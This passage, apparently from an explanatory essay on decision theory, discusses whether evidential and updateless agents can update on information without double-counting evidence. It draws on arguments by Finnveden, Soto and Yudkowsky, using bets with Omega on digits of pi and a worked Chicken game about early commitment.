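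One reply is that an agent can safely learn the beliefs she needs in order to reason as an EDT agent at all. In the bets that caused the trouble, Ann knew one statement, her copy knew the other, and each expected the other to choose as she did. If Ann had needed the first statement to reason as an EDT agent, her copy, who didn't know it, couldn't have been reasoning in the same way. So all of an agent's correlated counterparts must share the beliefs she needs for this reasoning, and nobody will count those beliefs twice.

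Finnveden thinks this works only if every correlated agent starts from the same core of beliefs, and it seems implausible to him that they all would. Two agents might build their priors from somewhat different sets of sentences and still make closely correlated choices. If each agent completed her whole prior before doing anything else, nobody could exploit her over time, because her probabilities would never change. But she might still have counted something twice while completing it, and no real agent can work out an entire prior in advance.

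Another reply is that Ann should try to do what an ideal reasoner would do. If she thinks such a reasoner would be updateless, she can act on her best guess about what its prior would recommend. She doesn't know how to form that guess, but updating agents have the same difficulty, since they don't know what an ideal updating reasoner would believe.

A bolder suggestion is that an EDT agent can update after all, if she thinks about enough other people. In a large universe, countless people are betting on questions they know very little about. If Ann's choice is evidence about all of theirs, she has to consider how their bets will turn out, and her own proof is almost no evidence about that. She should therefore bet in the way that does best on average across all those cases, which is also the best ex ante policy for her own case. Finnveden concedes that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying,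 because Ann still tends to count evidence twice and other people's bets merely outweigh that tendency. If she faced a decision important enough to outweigh the rest, she would count twice again.

Some people suggest acting on sensible rules of thumb for now, keeping options open, and leaving the choice of prior to people with more time and better advisers, including advanced AI. That may be good practical advice, but as Finnveden points out, it assumes that there is a coherent version of EDT to hand over to them, which he has come to doubt.

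### Letting acts depend on information

Soto thinks that even an agent with a perfectly good prior faces a trade-off between the benefits of acting on information and the benefits of following a policy. Omega could base its offer on a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. While Ann doesn't know the answer, she wants a policy of paying. If she works it out and lets it guide her, she will refuse whenever the answer goes against her, so Omega won't reward her when it goes the other way. But knowing the digit might be useful for something else, and she would lose that benefit if she never acted on it.

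If she could foresee every use of the digit, she could plan to use it in a quiz and ignore it when dealing with Omega. In practice she won't know which situations are coming, or even which facts she might learn, so she has to make broader rules.

The trade-off matters more when other people respond to her policy. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can stand firm or back down. Suppose each gets 5 if both back down. If only one stands firm, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both stand firm, each loses 50. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid the worst result, but an opponent who knows this will stand firm and get 10.

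It can therefore seem better to commit early. If Ann's prior probability that her opponent will back down is d, standing firm has an expected value of 10d − 50(1 − d) and backing down has an expected value of 5d. Standing firm is better if d is above 10/11, or about 91%. But if two players each start with a d of 95% and commit to standing firm before learning anything about each other, each expects to gain 7 and instead loses 50. Each might have realised the danger with a little more thought. But thinking about what an opponent will do is a way of learning about her, and a player may fear that what she learns will make her back down herself.

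Yudkowsky objects, in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because she responds to whatever she learns as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says he exaggerated in describing such agents as scared of information. The trade-off is about whether to let an act *depend* on what one learns. More dependence helps a player respond well to an opponent but can let the opponent exploit her. Soto sees no general rule for deciding how much dependence to allow that doesn't rely on the player's prior, and players with different priors may choose policies that lead to a bad outcome when combined.

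This reply seems correct. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent can't do worse by her own prior when she learns something, but it doesn't show that her prior was good. If her policy prescribes standing firm, a player who was 95% sure that her opponent would back down will stand firm even after she hears that he has committed to doing the same.

Another commenter suggests updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent who did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and she could still cooperate in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. She would do badly if Omega bet on digits of pi, but the commenter doubts this would happen often and thinks she could make a special commitment if it did. She would also be open to the losses from the two mathematical statements if she followed EDT and cared about her copy's winnings.

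Soto doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also points out that other agents might not follow the same restriction, and could try to gain an advantage by committing before doing the calculations. The agent would have to make the special commitment before she had thought about much else, so it might be a bad one.
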